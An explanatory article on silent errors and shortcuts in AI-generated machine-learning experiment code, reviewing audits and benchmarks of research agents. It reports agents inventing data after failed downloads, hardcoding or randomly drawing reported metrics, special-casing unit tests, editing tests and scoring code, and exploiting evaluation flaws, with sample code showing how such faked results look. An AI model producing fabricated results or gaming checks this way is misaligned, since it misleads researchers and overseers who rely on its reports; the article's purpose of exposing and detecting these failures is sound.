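# Silent errors and shortcuts in AI-generated machine learning experiment code

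## What a silent error is and why machine learning experiments hide it

A silent error is a fault that lets a program run and return a plausible but wrong result. Machine learning research is especially exposed to such errors because most of its findings are numbers computed by a program, and language models increasingly write that program. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that pick a problem, write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. It warns that a system that produces a manuscript may not have discovered anything, since the claim may rest on a run nobody can reproduce or on one result picked from many attempts.

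### An experiment as a program

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether their new method for recognising bird species in photographs beats the existing ones. The program loads a few thousand photographs, each labelled with its species, and splits them into three parts. The model learns from the training set. The researcher uses the validation set to choose between settings, such as how long to train. Neither step uses the held-out set, often called the test set, so the model's final score on it measures performance on new photographs.

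During training, the program feeds the model one small batch of photographs at a time and computes the loss, a number that grows with the size of the model's mistakes. The optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss. After thousands of these steps, the scoring code runs the model on the held-out set and computes a metric such as accuracy, the share of photographs it labels correctly. The program does the same for a baseline, an existing or deliberately simple method that the new one has to beat.

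Several parts of training are random, including the order of the photographs and the starting values of the parameters. Researchers therefore set a random seed, the number from which the program generates all its random choices, so that a second run can repeat the first. They also try several seeds to see how much the score varies by chance. Each run writes its scores to an execution log, and a person or a script copies them into the paper's table.

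Programmers normally guard against mistakes in code like this with unit tests, which run a function on an input with a known answer and check that the output matches. For example, a function that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius must return 100 for 212. Parts of an experiment can be tested this way, but the whole experiment cannot, because the researcher does not yet know how accurate the new method is.

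### Crashes and silent errors

Code that breaks visibly stops with an exception (an error message that names the problem), hangs, or runs out of memory. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, contrast these crash bugs with silent ones, which produce wrong outputs or degraded performance without an error. To detect a bug, software testers need an oracle, a rule for deciding whether a program has gone wrong. An exception serves as an oracle for any program, but eight of the nine kinds of silent bug that Zhang and colleagues distinguish have no general oracle, so a tester has to work out the right answer case by case. Of the 31 silent bugs they found in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, 74% had been in the library for more than three years.

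Those faults are in a shared library, which far more people read than the code of a single experiment. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, sorted 28 problems that PyTorch users had posted on Stack Overflow and that other researchers had since reproduced. Thirteen raised an exception, six were questions rather than bugs, and nine were silent errors. Silent errors probably make up a larger share of all bugs than of this sample, since people only post about faults they have noticed.

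### Why a wrong score looks ordinary

Gwardys traces the difficulty to testing a program "whose correct output is unknown". Researchers have rough expectations, and an accuracy of 2% or 100% would make most of them recheck the code. But if a bug turns a correct 84% into 81%, the method just looks slightly weaker, and if the bug is in the baseline, the new method looks slightly stronger than it is.

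Training can make silent errors harder to notice, because a model can adapt to a fault in the code around it. In a blog post, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives the example of a program that mirrors some of its training images to add variety, where the programmer forgets to mirror the labels to match. The network can still do well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored images and flip its own answers. Karpathy writes that a misconfigured network raises an exception only if you are lucky, and that most of the time it will train but "silently work a bit worse".

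A programmer can easily leave a model's last layer out of the optimizer by giving it an existing model's parameters and only then replacing the last layer with a new one for the task. The optimizer still holds the old layer's parameters, so the new layer stays at its random starting values. The earlier layers keep learning and partly compensate, so the loss falls much as expected. Gwardys planted this fault in 103 models. A smoke test, which runs a single training step and checks for an error, caught it in none of them. Training on one small batch until the model memorises it, a commonly recommended check, caught it in 5%. A check written for this particular fault catches nearly every case, but the programmer has to anticipate the fault to write it.

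Another bug in the Stack Overflow collection shuffled the inputs and the labels independently, so examples were paired with the wrong labels. The program raises no error, because there are as many labels as before and all of them are valid. Sophos' *debugging deep learning models* (2020) explains that a model trained this way can learn only the base rate, which for a classifier means leaning towards the most common answer. With a hundred equally common bird species, the score drops to about 1%, which reveals the bug. But if 85% of the photographs show sparrows, the bug can go unnoticed, because the model can score 85% by answering "sparrow" every time.

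Errors that raise the score are harder to catch because nobody has a reason to look for them when the result is good. In the PyCon DE talk *How to Trust Your Deep Learning Code*, a doctoral student recalls getting extremely good results and nearly finishing the paper before taking a last look at the code and finding the bug that had caused them. Without the bug, the results were poor. The error can also be outside the model. The blog post *Avoiding bugs in machine learning code, part 2* describes training one model and then accidentally evaluating a different one.

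Even comparing a buggy run with a correct one may not reveal the error quickly. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) plotted the losses of two such training runs, and they took 4,000 iterations, more than six hours, to differ by 3%. Most experiments have no correct run to compare against. Repeating the run with new seeds doesn't solve this, because every repetition contains the same bug and the scores may still agree.

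### The edit-and-run loop of a research agent

A research agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs experiments over many steps, and often writes the paper too. The model writes a script, and the surrounding software runs it and returns whatever the script printed, including any error message. The model edits the script in response and runs it again, until the script finishes and produces the files the task requires or the time runs out.

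Error messages drive much of this loop. *MLE-World* (2026) breaks down 1,700 agent steps into 561 first drafts, 561 improvements and 578 attempts at debugging. Across all the steps, 1,094 crashed, 525 ran cleanly and 81 timed out or stopped early. The nearly even split between the kinds of step suggests that the sample was balanced by design, so these figures should not be taken as a natural crash rate. Among the most common causes of crashes were values a function could not accept (230), faulty syntax (161) and names that the program had never defined (115). Python reports each of these with a description and a line number, which helps with debugging.

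Agents have become good at using that help. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) found that runtime errors the agent could not repair made up a small fraction of the failures that ended agents' attempts, and were even rarer in its larger trained model. The loop therefore removes faults that produce an error message but leaves those that don't, however often the agent runs the script.

The best direct evidence comes from physics, where *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild the computations in 30 published papers from scratch. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method and 92% for delivering what the task required, but only 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. No agent fully reproduced a single paper. These scores are dated, since stronger models have appeared, and they deserve less attention than how the errors went unnoticed.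 Wrong formulas often raised no exception, so the code ran to the end and produced plausible output that gave the agent little sign of trouble. Even when the output was visibly odd, the agents almost never traced the problem to its cause. In one case, the scripts ran without error but produced no output.

Qiu and colleagues also describe how the loop can end in a shortcut, meaning code that satisfies the form of a task without doing the work. The agent writes a reasonable simulation, which then fails, does not converge or runs too slowly. Instead of looking for the cause, the agent fills correctly formatted output files with results from a simplified formula or a fitted curve, or with typed-in values. The instructions had forbidden typed-in outputs, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that the agents drifted away from early instructions over a long run. A simpler explanation may also apply, since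 an agent can remove an error message by deleting the code that raised it as well as by repairing the fault.

*AIRA* (2026) argues that AI-written code in general tends to fail quietly, catching and discarding errors and returning default values instead. Its explanation is that a crash looks like the worst possible outcome and a discarded error looks like success. This is a theory, but it fits what Qiu and colleagues saw.

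Asking the agent to do the task again is a weak remedy. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared coding agents' faulty repairs of ordinary software across five runs of each task and found that each model made nearly the same wrong repair every time. Different models also tended to fail on the same tasks, so agreement between runs or models is poor evidence that the code is right.

### Bug, shortcut, fabrication and misconduct

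People who find a wrong number in a paper quickly start to argue about what to call it. The argument involves four concepts, each of which depends on different facts.

An honest bug is code that attempts the work but gets it wrong, such as the optimizer that leaves out the model's last layer, and a shortcut is code that skips the work.

The benchmarks use "fabrication" to mean a mismatch between a paper and its code. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, counts any discrepancy between the method a paper describes and what its code does, or between the reported results and those the code produces. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive, although the word suggests one, and *FABSCORE*'s list of causes includes ordinary implementation bugs as well as hard-coded values. The test misses misleading results when a paper openly describes a faulty procedure and the code follows it,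 because the paper and code match.

Other auditors use different criteria. *FARS* (2026), which documents an automated system that wrote 166 papers, counts a case as a violation only if it is deceptive or contradicts the recorded files, so ordinary methodological weakness does not count. Rates from audits with different rules are not directly comparable.

Misconduct is a finding about a person, and the US rule for research funded by the Public Health Service requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, according to *Research Misconduct*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so misconduct does not require a deliberate lie. The federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2025) lists "honest error" among the terms that the revision of the rule set out to define. The revised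 rule governs allegations received from 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*. Much machine learning research has other funders and falls outside the rule, but the rule is still a useful guide to what "intent" has to mean.

These notions do not always coincide, as one hard case shows. An agent types in a placeholder accuracy of 0.87 to test the script that draws the results table before training has finished, intending to replace it later. Then the training run crashes, the agent spends forty steps on repairs, and the placeholder stays in the script, so the paper reports an accuracy of 87%.

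This is an honest mistake, and a familiar one to programmers. The line of code still becomes a shortcut once its value replaces the measurement, because the table then contains a number that no experiment produced. Under the benchmarks' definition, it becomes fabrication when the paper presents 0.87 as a measured result. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) applies the same rule to placeholder files, so a made-up response from an outside AI service counts as fabrication if the report claims that the call was real. Whether there was misconduct depends on the researcher who submitted the paper. A researcher who had no reason to expect placeholders made a mistake, but one who knew that agents leave them behind and did not care to look comes close to recklessness.

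The code could be identical whether or not the agent meant to replace the number. A comment such as "replace later" would suggest that it did, but agents do not always leave one. An auditor who has only the files can establish the shortcut and the mismatch, but usually cannot determine the motive.

### Where each failure enters the pipeline

*VeriLoop* (2026) points out that a script can return a success exit code and create every required file even though its results are fabricated. The fault may lie at any stage. When Chen and colleagues find several faults behind one number, they label the number by the earliest fault, in the order data, experiment, result. The table follows the same order, though silent fallbacks and swallowed exceptions can occur at any stage.

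| Stage | Failure | What happens | Why the number looks plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the data | Mock data | The code invents examples in place of the real dataset | Training and scoring run normally on the invented examples |
| Load the data | Silent fallback | After a failure the code substitutes a default dataset, value or method | The run finishes, and the log may not mention the substitution |
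| Split and tune | Leakage | Information from the held-out set reaches training or tuning | The model really earns the score, on cases that are no longer new |
| Train | Swallowed exception | The code catches an error, discards it and continues | An incomplete run still yields a score |
| Train or score | Wrong formula | The code computes something other than the paper describes | The result often falls in the expected range |
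| Score | Special-casing | The code recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers | Every test passes |
| Score | Altered scoring code | The agent changes how the program computes the metric | The metric keeps its familiar name |
| Score | Hardcoded result | The agent types in the value or draws it from a random generator | The agent can choose a believable value |
| Choose what to report | Selected run | The agent reports the best of many runs as if it were the only one | A real run produced the number |
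| Write the table | Misattribution | A real number appears under the wrong experiment, metric or run | A search of the logs finds the number |

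## Hardcoded results and mocked data

A hardcoded result is a typed-in or randomly generated value that replaces an experiment's output, while mock data replaces the experiment's input with invented examples. Chen and colleagues audited 144 AI-written papers for *FABSCORE*. They found that mock data caused about two-thirds of the mismatches involving data, and that hardcoded or simulated values were the most common cause of mismatches involving the experiment.

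### Legitimate constants and invented data

Almost every experiment contains hardcoded numbers, and many contain invented data, so neither is a fault in itself. A learning rate of 0.001, for example, is a setting the researcher chose, and the paper reports it as one. A researcher may also hardcode a baseline's accuracy from another publication, as long as the paper cites the source. Programmers write test fixtures, which are small invented inputs, such as three fake photographs used to check that a loading function works. Researchers also generate whole synthetic benchmarks, often because they then know the right answers exactly.

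Hardcoded results and mocked data are acceptable only if the paper accurately describes how the code produced its numbers. For example, "Our method labelled 87% of the held-out photographs correctly" is true only if the code ran the method on those photographs and counted the correct labels. If the code contains the line `accuracy = 0.87` instead, the claim is false, even if the method would have scored 87%. If the code generated the photographs, the claim can still be true as long as the paper describes them as generated.

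Each sentence in a paper has to pass the test separately. If the abstract claims results on real data but the data were simulated, the abstract is false even if an appendix mentions the simulation. Disclosing it in a code comment doesn't help either, because most readers of the paper never open the code. A number can also pass the test without being useful. Readers would learn nothing about a method from scores drawn at random to illustrate a chart, even if the paper truthfully described them that way.

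### Four code patterns

The invented examples below use the bird classifier from the previous section. The simplest pattern is a typed-in list of scores:

```python
methods  = ["Ours", "Baseline A", "Baseline B"]
accuracy = [0.87, 0.81, 0.74]
draw_results_table(methods, accuracy)
```

The table looks the same as one built from measurements. A list like this is easy to spot if someone opens the file, and the scores don't vary between runs, which may look odd in a paper that claims to have used several seeds. Drawing the metric from a normal distribution around a chosen mean removes that oddity:

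```python
def evaluate(model, photos, seed):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    return rng.normal(loc=0.87, scale=0.02)
```

The function accepts a model and a set of photographs but uses neither, and generates its scores from random draws. Five seeds give five slightly different scores, so the paper can report a mean, a standard deviation and a significance test. Because each seed fixes the draws, anyone who reruns the script gets the same scores, and the result looks reproducible.

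In the third pattern the code generates a dataset and gives it a real dataset's name. CUB-200 is a real collection of bird photographs, which this function never opens:

```python
def load_cub200():
    rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
    species = rng.integers(0, 200, size=6000)
    centres = rng.normal(size=(200, 16))
    noise   = rng.normal(scale=1.0, size=(6000, 16))
    return centres[species] + noise, species
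```

The function generates an artificial point for each of 200 species and scatters examples around it. The model actually trains on these examples, the loss falls, and the scoring code counts correct answers on examples the model has not seen. But the score depends mostly on how widely the examples are scattered, which the programmer set with `scale`, and it contains no information about birds.

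The fourth pattern puts a simulated model behind a real model's name:

```python
class Llama3:
    def answer(self, question, correct_answer):
        if random.random() < 0.9:
            return correct_answer
        return "I don't know"
```

Here the calling code passes the correct answer along with the question, and the class returns that answer nine times out of ten. The scoring code then computes an accuracy of about 90%, even though no language model ran. Programmers have good reasons to write classes like this, such as testing the scoring code without paying for thousands of calls to the real model, but the class becomes a problem when the 90% accuracy is reported in the results table.

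### Submissions to Agents4Science 2025

Agents4Science was an open conference that *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes as the first where AI agents were both primary authors and reviewers, with humans as co-authors and co-reviewers. Many submissions came with code, so auditors could compare it with the papers.

Submission 220 reported that its method, BiCA, succeeded in 85.5% (±4.5 points) of attempts at a navigation task. The paper defined the success rate as the fraction of episodes that reach the goal within the step limit. According to Chen and colleagues, the evaluation script instead set a base success rate of 0.85 and drew values around it from a normal distribution, as in the second pattern above.

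*Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) appears to be a public version of the submission, since it has the same method name, the same number in the same table and the same definition of success. It shows that one experiment can contain both legitimate and illegitimate simulation. An AI moves through an eight-by-eight grid of randomly placed obstacles and sees only the squares around it, while a partner who sees the whole map sends it short messages. The paper discloses that the grid is invented and that the partner is a program standing in for a human, so its description of them is true. The success rate fails the test because the paper describes counting episodes, but the audited script drew random numbers.

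The paper also gives a baseline success rate of 70.3%, a p-value below 0.001 and a very large standardised effect size of 2.97. If the baseline came from the same kind of random draw, these statistics measure only the gap between two chosen means relative to a chosen spread.

A careful reader could have become suspicious without seeing the code. In Li and Song's ablation study, which changes parts or settings of a method to see how much each one matters, the best variant succeeded in 15.6% of episodes, compared with 85.5% for the main method. One explanation is that the variants really ran and the main comparison did not. Shorter training for the variants could also account for some of the gap. The audit concerns the code submitted to the conference and does not establish who wrote the random draw or why.

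Submission 307 proposed a way to detect anomalies in networks that change over time. In a section on real datasets, it claimed a 15–30% relative improvement over existing methods in F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real anomalies with the share of real anomalies that the method flags. Chen and colleagues found no experiment in the repository that made this comparison on any real dataset. They found a hardcoded list of F1 scores (0.85, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.65) labeled "Our Method", and a comment that read "For demonstration, creating synthetic data".

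The quoted line doesn't make clear what the four numbers stand for. If the first belongs to the new method and the others to three baselines, the improvements are 18%, 25% and 31%, close to the range in the paper. Chen and colleagues classify the case under data because they label each claim by its earliest fault, but it also contains a hardcoded result.

The evidence for Submission 307, which the conference rejected, is somewhat stronger than for Submission 220. Human experts checked the flagged claims in Chen and colleagues' sample of 30 papers, which included Submission 307 but not Submission 220, and confirmed 142 of the 144 flags.

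A third submission, number 295, described a search for new catalysts that used GPT-4 to propose more than 250 candidate alloys and density functional theory (DFT), a standard way of calculating a material's energy from quantum mechanics, to test them. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), which Claude Code wrote, found that the program returned three hardcoded candidates if the user had not supplied an API key for the language model. The program also generated the energies randomly instead of calculating them with DFT.

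Those random numbers cannot explain the paper's results either. The paper reports that 82% of the candidates were stable, meaning a measure of their excess energy was below 0.05 electronvolts per atom. The screening function drew that measure uniformly between 0 and 0.2, so about 25% of candidates should have passed. Another function in the repository would have passed about half. The audit also found result files that no code in the repository could have produced. Real calculations may therefore exist elsewhere, and the audit recommended asking the authors for the code they had used.

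The audit treats values with 16 decimal places as a sign of placeholder data, but this is weak evidence because Python routinely prints computed numbers that way. The mismatch between the code and the 82% is better evidence.

### From a blocked computation to a finished file

The repositories show only the final code. For *PRBench*, the physics benchmark from March 2026, Qiu and colleagues could read the agents' execution traces, which show more about how the agents worked. In several tasks, they saw the shortcut described in the previous section, where an agent's simulation fails and it fills the required files without doing the computation.

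The simulations failed partly because the agents worked under tight limits of 2 to 8 gigabytes of memory and 13 minutes to six hours per task. Agents often ran out of memory because they stored very large tables of numbers in full when they needed a compact representation. The substitute files had the right names and columns, so they would have passed a check for missing or malformed files.

In one task, the agent had to reproduce results from the density matrix renormalization group, a method for calculating the properties of long chains of interacting quantum particles. The method first builds the chain in a warm-up stage, then sweeps back and forth along it to improve the approximation. The agent's program contained all the expected parts, but the sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up. The plotting scripts did not use the simulation's output and instead drew exponential decay curves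 from hardcoded constants. Quantities in such chains often do decay exponentially, so the curves looked plausible, but several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

Language models are trained on many papers, so they can often generate values that look roughly like real results. This makes their hardcoded results and mocked data harder to recognise than arbitrary numbers.

Similar incidents occurred in Earth science. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogue 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group built to analyse climate and environmental data. When a download failed, agents sometimes put random numbers in variables named as if they held climate-model output. In one session, every route to an online archive failed, the last at a payment page. The agent then invented the data it could not download, and a person noticed only when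 reading the final response.

During early development, the group also found made-up lookup tables and climatologies, which are records of typical conditions over many years. The systems had published both with high stated confidence, citing real but unrelated datasets. A reader who checked a citation would have found a real dataset and might have looked no further. Kuznetsov and colleagues chose the incidents to illustrate kinds of failure, and they warn against inferring rates from them.

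In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents open-ended research tasks drawn from conference workshops. For the experiments, they ran Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, on ten tasks with four graphics processors. From the comments of human and AI reviewers, they found that agents tended to produce fabricated or unverified results after the code had failed to run. This was part of a wider problem that affected about 80% of cases.

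Experiments often fail, so agents often have the chance to substitute hardcoded results or mocked data for real ones. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a team that used six agents, built with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, to pursue four research ideas. Three of the ideas failed during implementation or evaluation, and the team reported those failures. The fourth became a paper that Agents4Science accepted.

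If agents use stand-ins when a step is blocked, they should invent less data when they already have the data they need. *FABSCORE* provides some evidence for this. Chen and colleagues found no data mismatches in the 30 papers they audited from The AI Scientist, an automated research system, and suggest this is because it starts from fixed datasets and a working codebase. The comparison with other systems is rough, since they also used different models and attempted different kinds of research.

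### Instruction drift over long runs

Qiu and colleagues attribute the breaches of the *PRBench* ban on hardcoded outputs partly to instruction drift, in which early instructions lose influence over a long run. This is plausible because a language model chooses each step based on the text in its context. After a long stretch of code and error messages, a prohibition near the beginning is a small part of that text, and some agent software shortens or summarises the older parts.

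However, the explanation rests on a reading of the traces, and it does not easily account for why the agents broke the ban on typed-in outputs but still followed the instructions about which files to produce and in what format. If all the instructions had faded equally, the agents should have forgotten file names and column headings as well.

The drift explanation could still hold if the agent keeps seeing the format instructions but not the ban. An agent that checks its output folder sees the file names again, but nothing there mentions the ban. If so, the length of the run matters less than what the agent sees just before it writes the files.

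Run length is also confounded with difficulty. Runs often become long because the computation keeps failing, which also gives the agent a reason to substitute fabricated output. Long runs would therefore be associated with fabricated files even if the agent remembered every instruction.

A conflict between instructions explains more of the evidence. The agent must deliver a file of results and include only computed results, but it cannot get the computation to work. If it has no accepted way to report failure, it must break one of these requirements. A missing file is easier to notice than an invented one, so the agent may be under more pressure to supply the file. The Earth science incidents fit this account, since the invention came immediately after a failed download or a payment page. Drift could still influence which requirement the agent drops.

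Experimenters could tell the two explanations apart by blocking the computation at the start of some runs. If drift is the main cause, agents should rarely invent results that early, and repeating the ban just before the agent writes its files should prevent most later cases. If the conflict is the main cause, agents should invent results early too, and letting them submit an empty file with an explanation should help more than reminding them of the ban.

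Kuznetsov and colleagues have adopted something close to that permission. One of their design rules is that "unknown" must be an acceptable answer, and a tool that cannot reach its real source must return an explicit failure that names the missing piece. They also run a program that inspects the agents' code before execution and blocks random numbers presented as model output, and it has since caught real cases. These rules come from experience running the systems rather than from a controlled comparison, so it is unclear how much each one helps.

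### Why stand-ins survive, and why their labels do too

Many stand-ins begin as sensible debugging aids, like the placeholder accuracy in the previous section. A stand-in has to return the same kind of object as the real function to be useful in a test, so nothing later in the program breaks if the agent forgets to replace it. Once the test passes, the agent also no longer sees the error that would have led it back to that code.

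The obstacle that led to the stand-in may still be there when it is time to replace it. The dataset may require a licence, or the training may not fit into the remaining time. Submission 295 shows how a temporary stand-in can become permanent. Its three hardcoded catalysts had a comment marking them as for testing, and the program used them whenever the language model's API key was missing. Anyone who ran the code without a key would have got the test candidates, possibly without realising it. The section on silent fallbacks covers such substitutions.

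Information about a stand-in can also be lost between stages of the work. In *MLR-Bench*, a coding agent ran the experiments and a language model then wrote the paper from a report, the figures and a log of the commands. A comment such as "placeholder until training finishes" appears in the code, but the score goes into a results file under a heading such as "accuracy", where it looks like any other score. A model that writes from the results has no particular indication that the score is a stand-in.

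However, the comment usually stays in the code, so stand-ins are often easy to recognise once someone looks. Language models tend to annotate their code as they write it, and an agent has no reason to describe a stand-in as anything else. In Submission 295, the Agents4Science audit found the comments "Mock DFT results for demonstration" and "Random offset for demonstration", and a function called `_mock_candidates`. In one of the Earth science sessions, an agent needed a land-sea map for its reference data, borrowed one from a climate model it was supposed to be evaluating, and acknowledged the shortcut in a comment.

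Labels like these are some evidence against a plan to deceive, since someone who wanted to hide an invented result would probably not call it a mock. They are weaker evidence about the later decision to report the number, which another model or a person may have made. Chen and colleagues are not entirely consistent about intent. Their definition of fabrication doesn't require it, but in their instructions to their auditing agent they call hardcoded metrics "obvious and deliberate malfeasance".

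Searching a repository for words such as "mock", "dummy", "placeholder" and "for demonstration" is an easy first step in finding mocked data and results. The search will also turn up legitimate test fixtures, and it will miss stand-ins with ordinary names, such as a function called `evaluate` that returns a random number. It is probably less effective than the documented cases suggest, because auditors find labelled stand-ins more easily than unlabelled ones.

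## Special-cased tests and altered scoring code

Special-casing and altering scoring code both let a program pass a check without having the property the check is meant to test. Special-cased code detects a test's inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the general problem. An agent that alters the scoring code changes how the test or metric is calculated without changing the program's real performance.

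AI developers call both special-cased tests and altered scoring code "reward hacking", a broader term for satisfying the rules of a task but not its purpose. Anthropic's (2025) system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which reports the company's tests of the models, gives two examples. They are hard-coding, or "writing solutions that directly output expected values", and special-casing, or "writing insufficiently general solutions" (quoted in an online forum by Taucher, 2025). The two overlap because code that returns the expected value for a test usually has to recognise the test first.

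### A metric function with three tests

Suppose that the earlier model, which scores 85% by always answering "sparrow", gets only photographs of robins wrong. To expose such models, the researcher asks an agent to write a function for balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers for each species, averaged across species. The researcher includes three unit tests with the request, in which S stands for sparrow and R for robin.

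| True labels | Model's answers | Correct balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SSRR | SSRR | 1.0 |
| SSSR | SSSS | 0.5 |
| SSRR | SRRR | 0.75 |

In the middle row, the model gets all three sparrows right and misses the only robin, and the average of 100% and 0% is 50%. The agent writes this function:

```python
def balanced_accuracy(labels, answers):
    known = {("SSRR", "SSRR"): 1.0,
             ("SSSR", "SSSS"): 0.5,
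             ("SSRR", "SRRR"): 0.75}
    if (labels, answers) in known:
        return known[(labels, answers)]
    return share_correct(labels, answers)
```

All three tests pass, but for any other input the function returns ordinary accuracy. Given 17 sparrows, 3 robins and a model that always answers "sparrow", it returns 0.85 instead of the correct 0.5. The researcher wanted the metric to detect models like this one.

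The agent could have passed all the tests with a single exception for the middle row instead of the whole list, because ordinary accuracy happens to give the right answer in the first and last rows. A reader could easily miss that exception in a long file. A fourth test that the agent had not seen would expose either the list or the exception.

The agent could also have edited the middle test to expect 0.75, which is what ordinary accuracy returns. If its task was to raise the model's score, it could have changed the evaluation script instead:

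```python
def evaluate(model, photos, labels):
    answers, confidence = model.predict(photos)
    sure = confidence > 0.9
    return balanced_accuracy(labels[sure], answers[sure])
```

Even with a correct `balanced_accuracy`, this script scores only the photographs on which the model is confident. Those tend to be the easy ones, so the score rises although the model has not changed. A paper could legitimately report such a score if it explained the rule and gave the share of photographs left out, but here the table still labels it "balanced accuracy". In *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), small open models given machine learning tasks tried to alter the evaluation script in about half of their runs.

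An agent can special-case a test only if the right answer is already known, which isn't the case for the main result of a new experiment. Special-casing is therefore mostly a risk in helper functions like this one, attempts to reproduce published numbers, and tasks where a program checks the agent's work.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

An early public case came from such an automatic check. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that writes kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The system translated PyTorch code into CUDA, the programming platform for Nvidia's processors, and then used evolutionary search, which produces many variants, keeps those that score best and builds new ones from them. Sakana AI reported optimising 186 of 250 tasks with a median speedup of 1.52 times, and said a few operations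 ran at least 50 times faster.

A Twitter user examined the kernels and found that some were bogus, as the newsletter Import AI (2025) described. Sakana AI then acknowledged in a statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, the exploit let a kernel avoid the correctness check.

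*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a form of this exploit in which the kernel does nothing. The evaluation code first runs a trusted version of the operation, which leaves the right answer in the processor's memory. If the program then gives the new kernel the same region of memory for its output, the right answer is already there. The evaluation code marks the kernel correct and records a very short running time.

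The lab also lists shortcuts that don't rely on a memory flaw. In one, the model writes a real kernel but never calls it, and its program runs a standard library function instead. The output is correct, so checking only the output cannot detect the substitution.

A fiftyfold speedup is suspicious, but an exploit that made a kernel look 1.5 times faster would probably have attracted much less attention, as with the small errors in accuracy described earlier.

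### METR's tests of research engineering

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported frequent reward hacking on RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes one method, in which models such as OpenAI's o3 replaced the function that reads the clock, which made the scoring program mismeasure how long their code took. This improved the code's score without making it faster.

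METR also varied a task's wording to see whether a clearer request would help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Share of runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to the approach the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A claim that the code will support Alzheimer's research, with a request to avoid shortcuts | 70% |

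None of the requests in the table came close to stopping the behaviour. Every figure is a multiple of five, which is consistent with about 20 runs per prompt. With so few runs, the differences between the rows could easily be chance, so the 95% does not show that appealing to the designer's intentions makes the behaviour more common.

The rates may not carry over to every model or set-up. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week effort by a participant in an AI safety course to repeat the findings, in which 7 of 10 runs looked like genuine attempts at the task.

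### Tests that contradict the specification

On an ordinary benchmark, a special-cased pass looks the same as a real one until someone reads the code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong et al.) therefore uses tasks that an honest solution should fail. The tasks come from two established coding benchmarks, with tests that Claude Sonnet 4 altered to contradict the written specification.

ImpossibleBench has two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays and a second test requires a different result for the same input. Agents had instructions to follow the specification, to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to modify the tests. A pass therefore almost always indicates a shortcut.

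The 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench are self-contained programming puzzles, while the 349 from SWE-bench are repairs to real open-source projects with many files. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran the original repair and an empty change against the altered tests, and discarded a task if either one passed. They could not run the same check on the puzzles because they had no standard solutions for them.

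GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Models took far fewer shortcuts on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. These models date from 2025, so the effects of the set-up are now more informative than the rates.

#### How the agents passed

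Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. For example, when a test wrongly required two objects to be different, Sonnet 3.7 reversed the requirement and added a comment explaining why they had to be the same. In the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of these models' shortcuts.

OpenAI's models used more varied methods. In one task, a test required a single value to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the value in a class whose equality check returned "true" for any string. This left the test file untouched but made its comparison meaningless, so it combines features of special-casing and altered scoring code.

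Other agents wrote code that behaved differently each time the test called it. When a test of a database tool required two different outputs for the same input, Sonnet 3.7 added a counter so that its code returned the second output on the second call. The code also checked for the exact option names in the test, so ordinary users of the tool would never have triggered this behavior.

#### Prompts, access to the tests and a way to stop

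The prompt's wording strongly affected how often models took shortcuts on the puzzles. When the prompt asked for a function that met the specification and forbade changes to the tests, GPT-5 and o3 took shortcuts in more than 85% of the conflicting tasks. A stricter prompt, which told them to stop if they found a flawed test and not to tailor the code to it, lowered the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. A similar change had much less effect on the larger SWE-bench tasks, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

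Hiding the tests reduced passes to almost zero, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from code that the agent had made flexible enough to handle unexpected tests, so a pass is not quite proof of a shortcut. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on solvable tasks. This restriction worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but it cannot prevent special-casing, because the agent can still see the inputs it needs to recognise.

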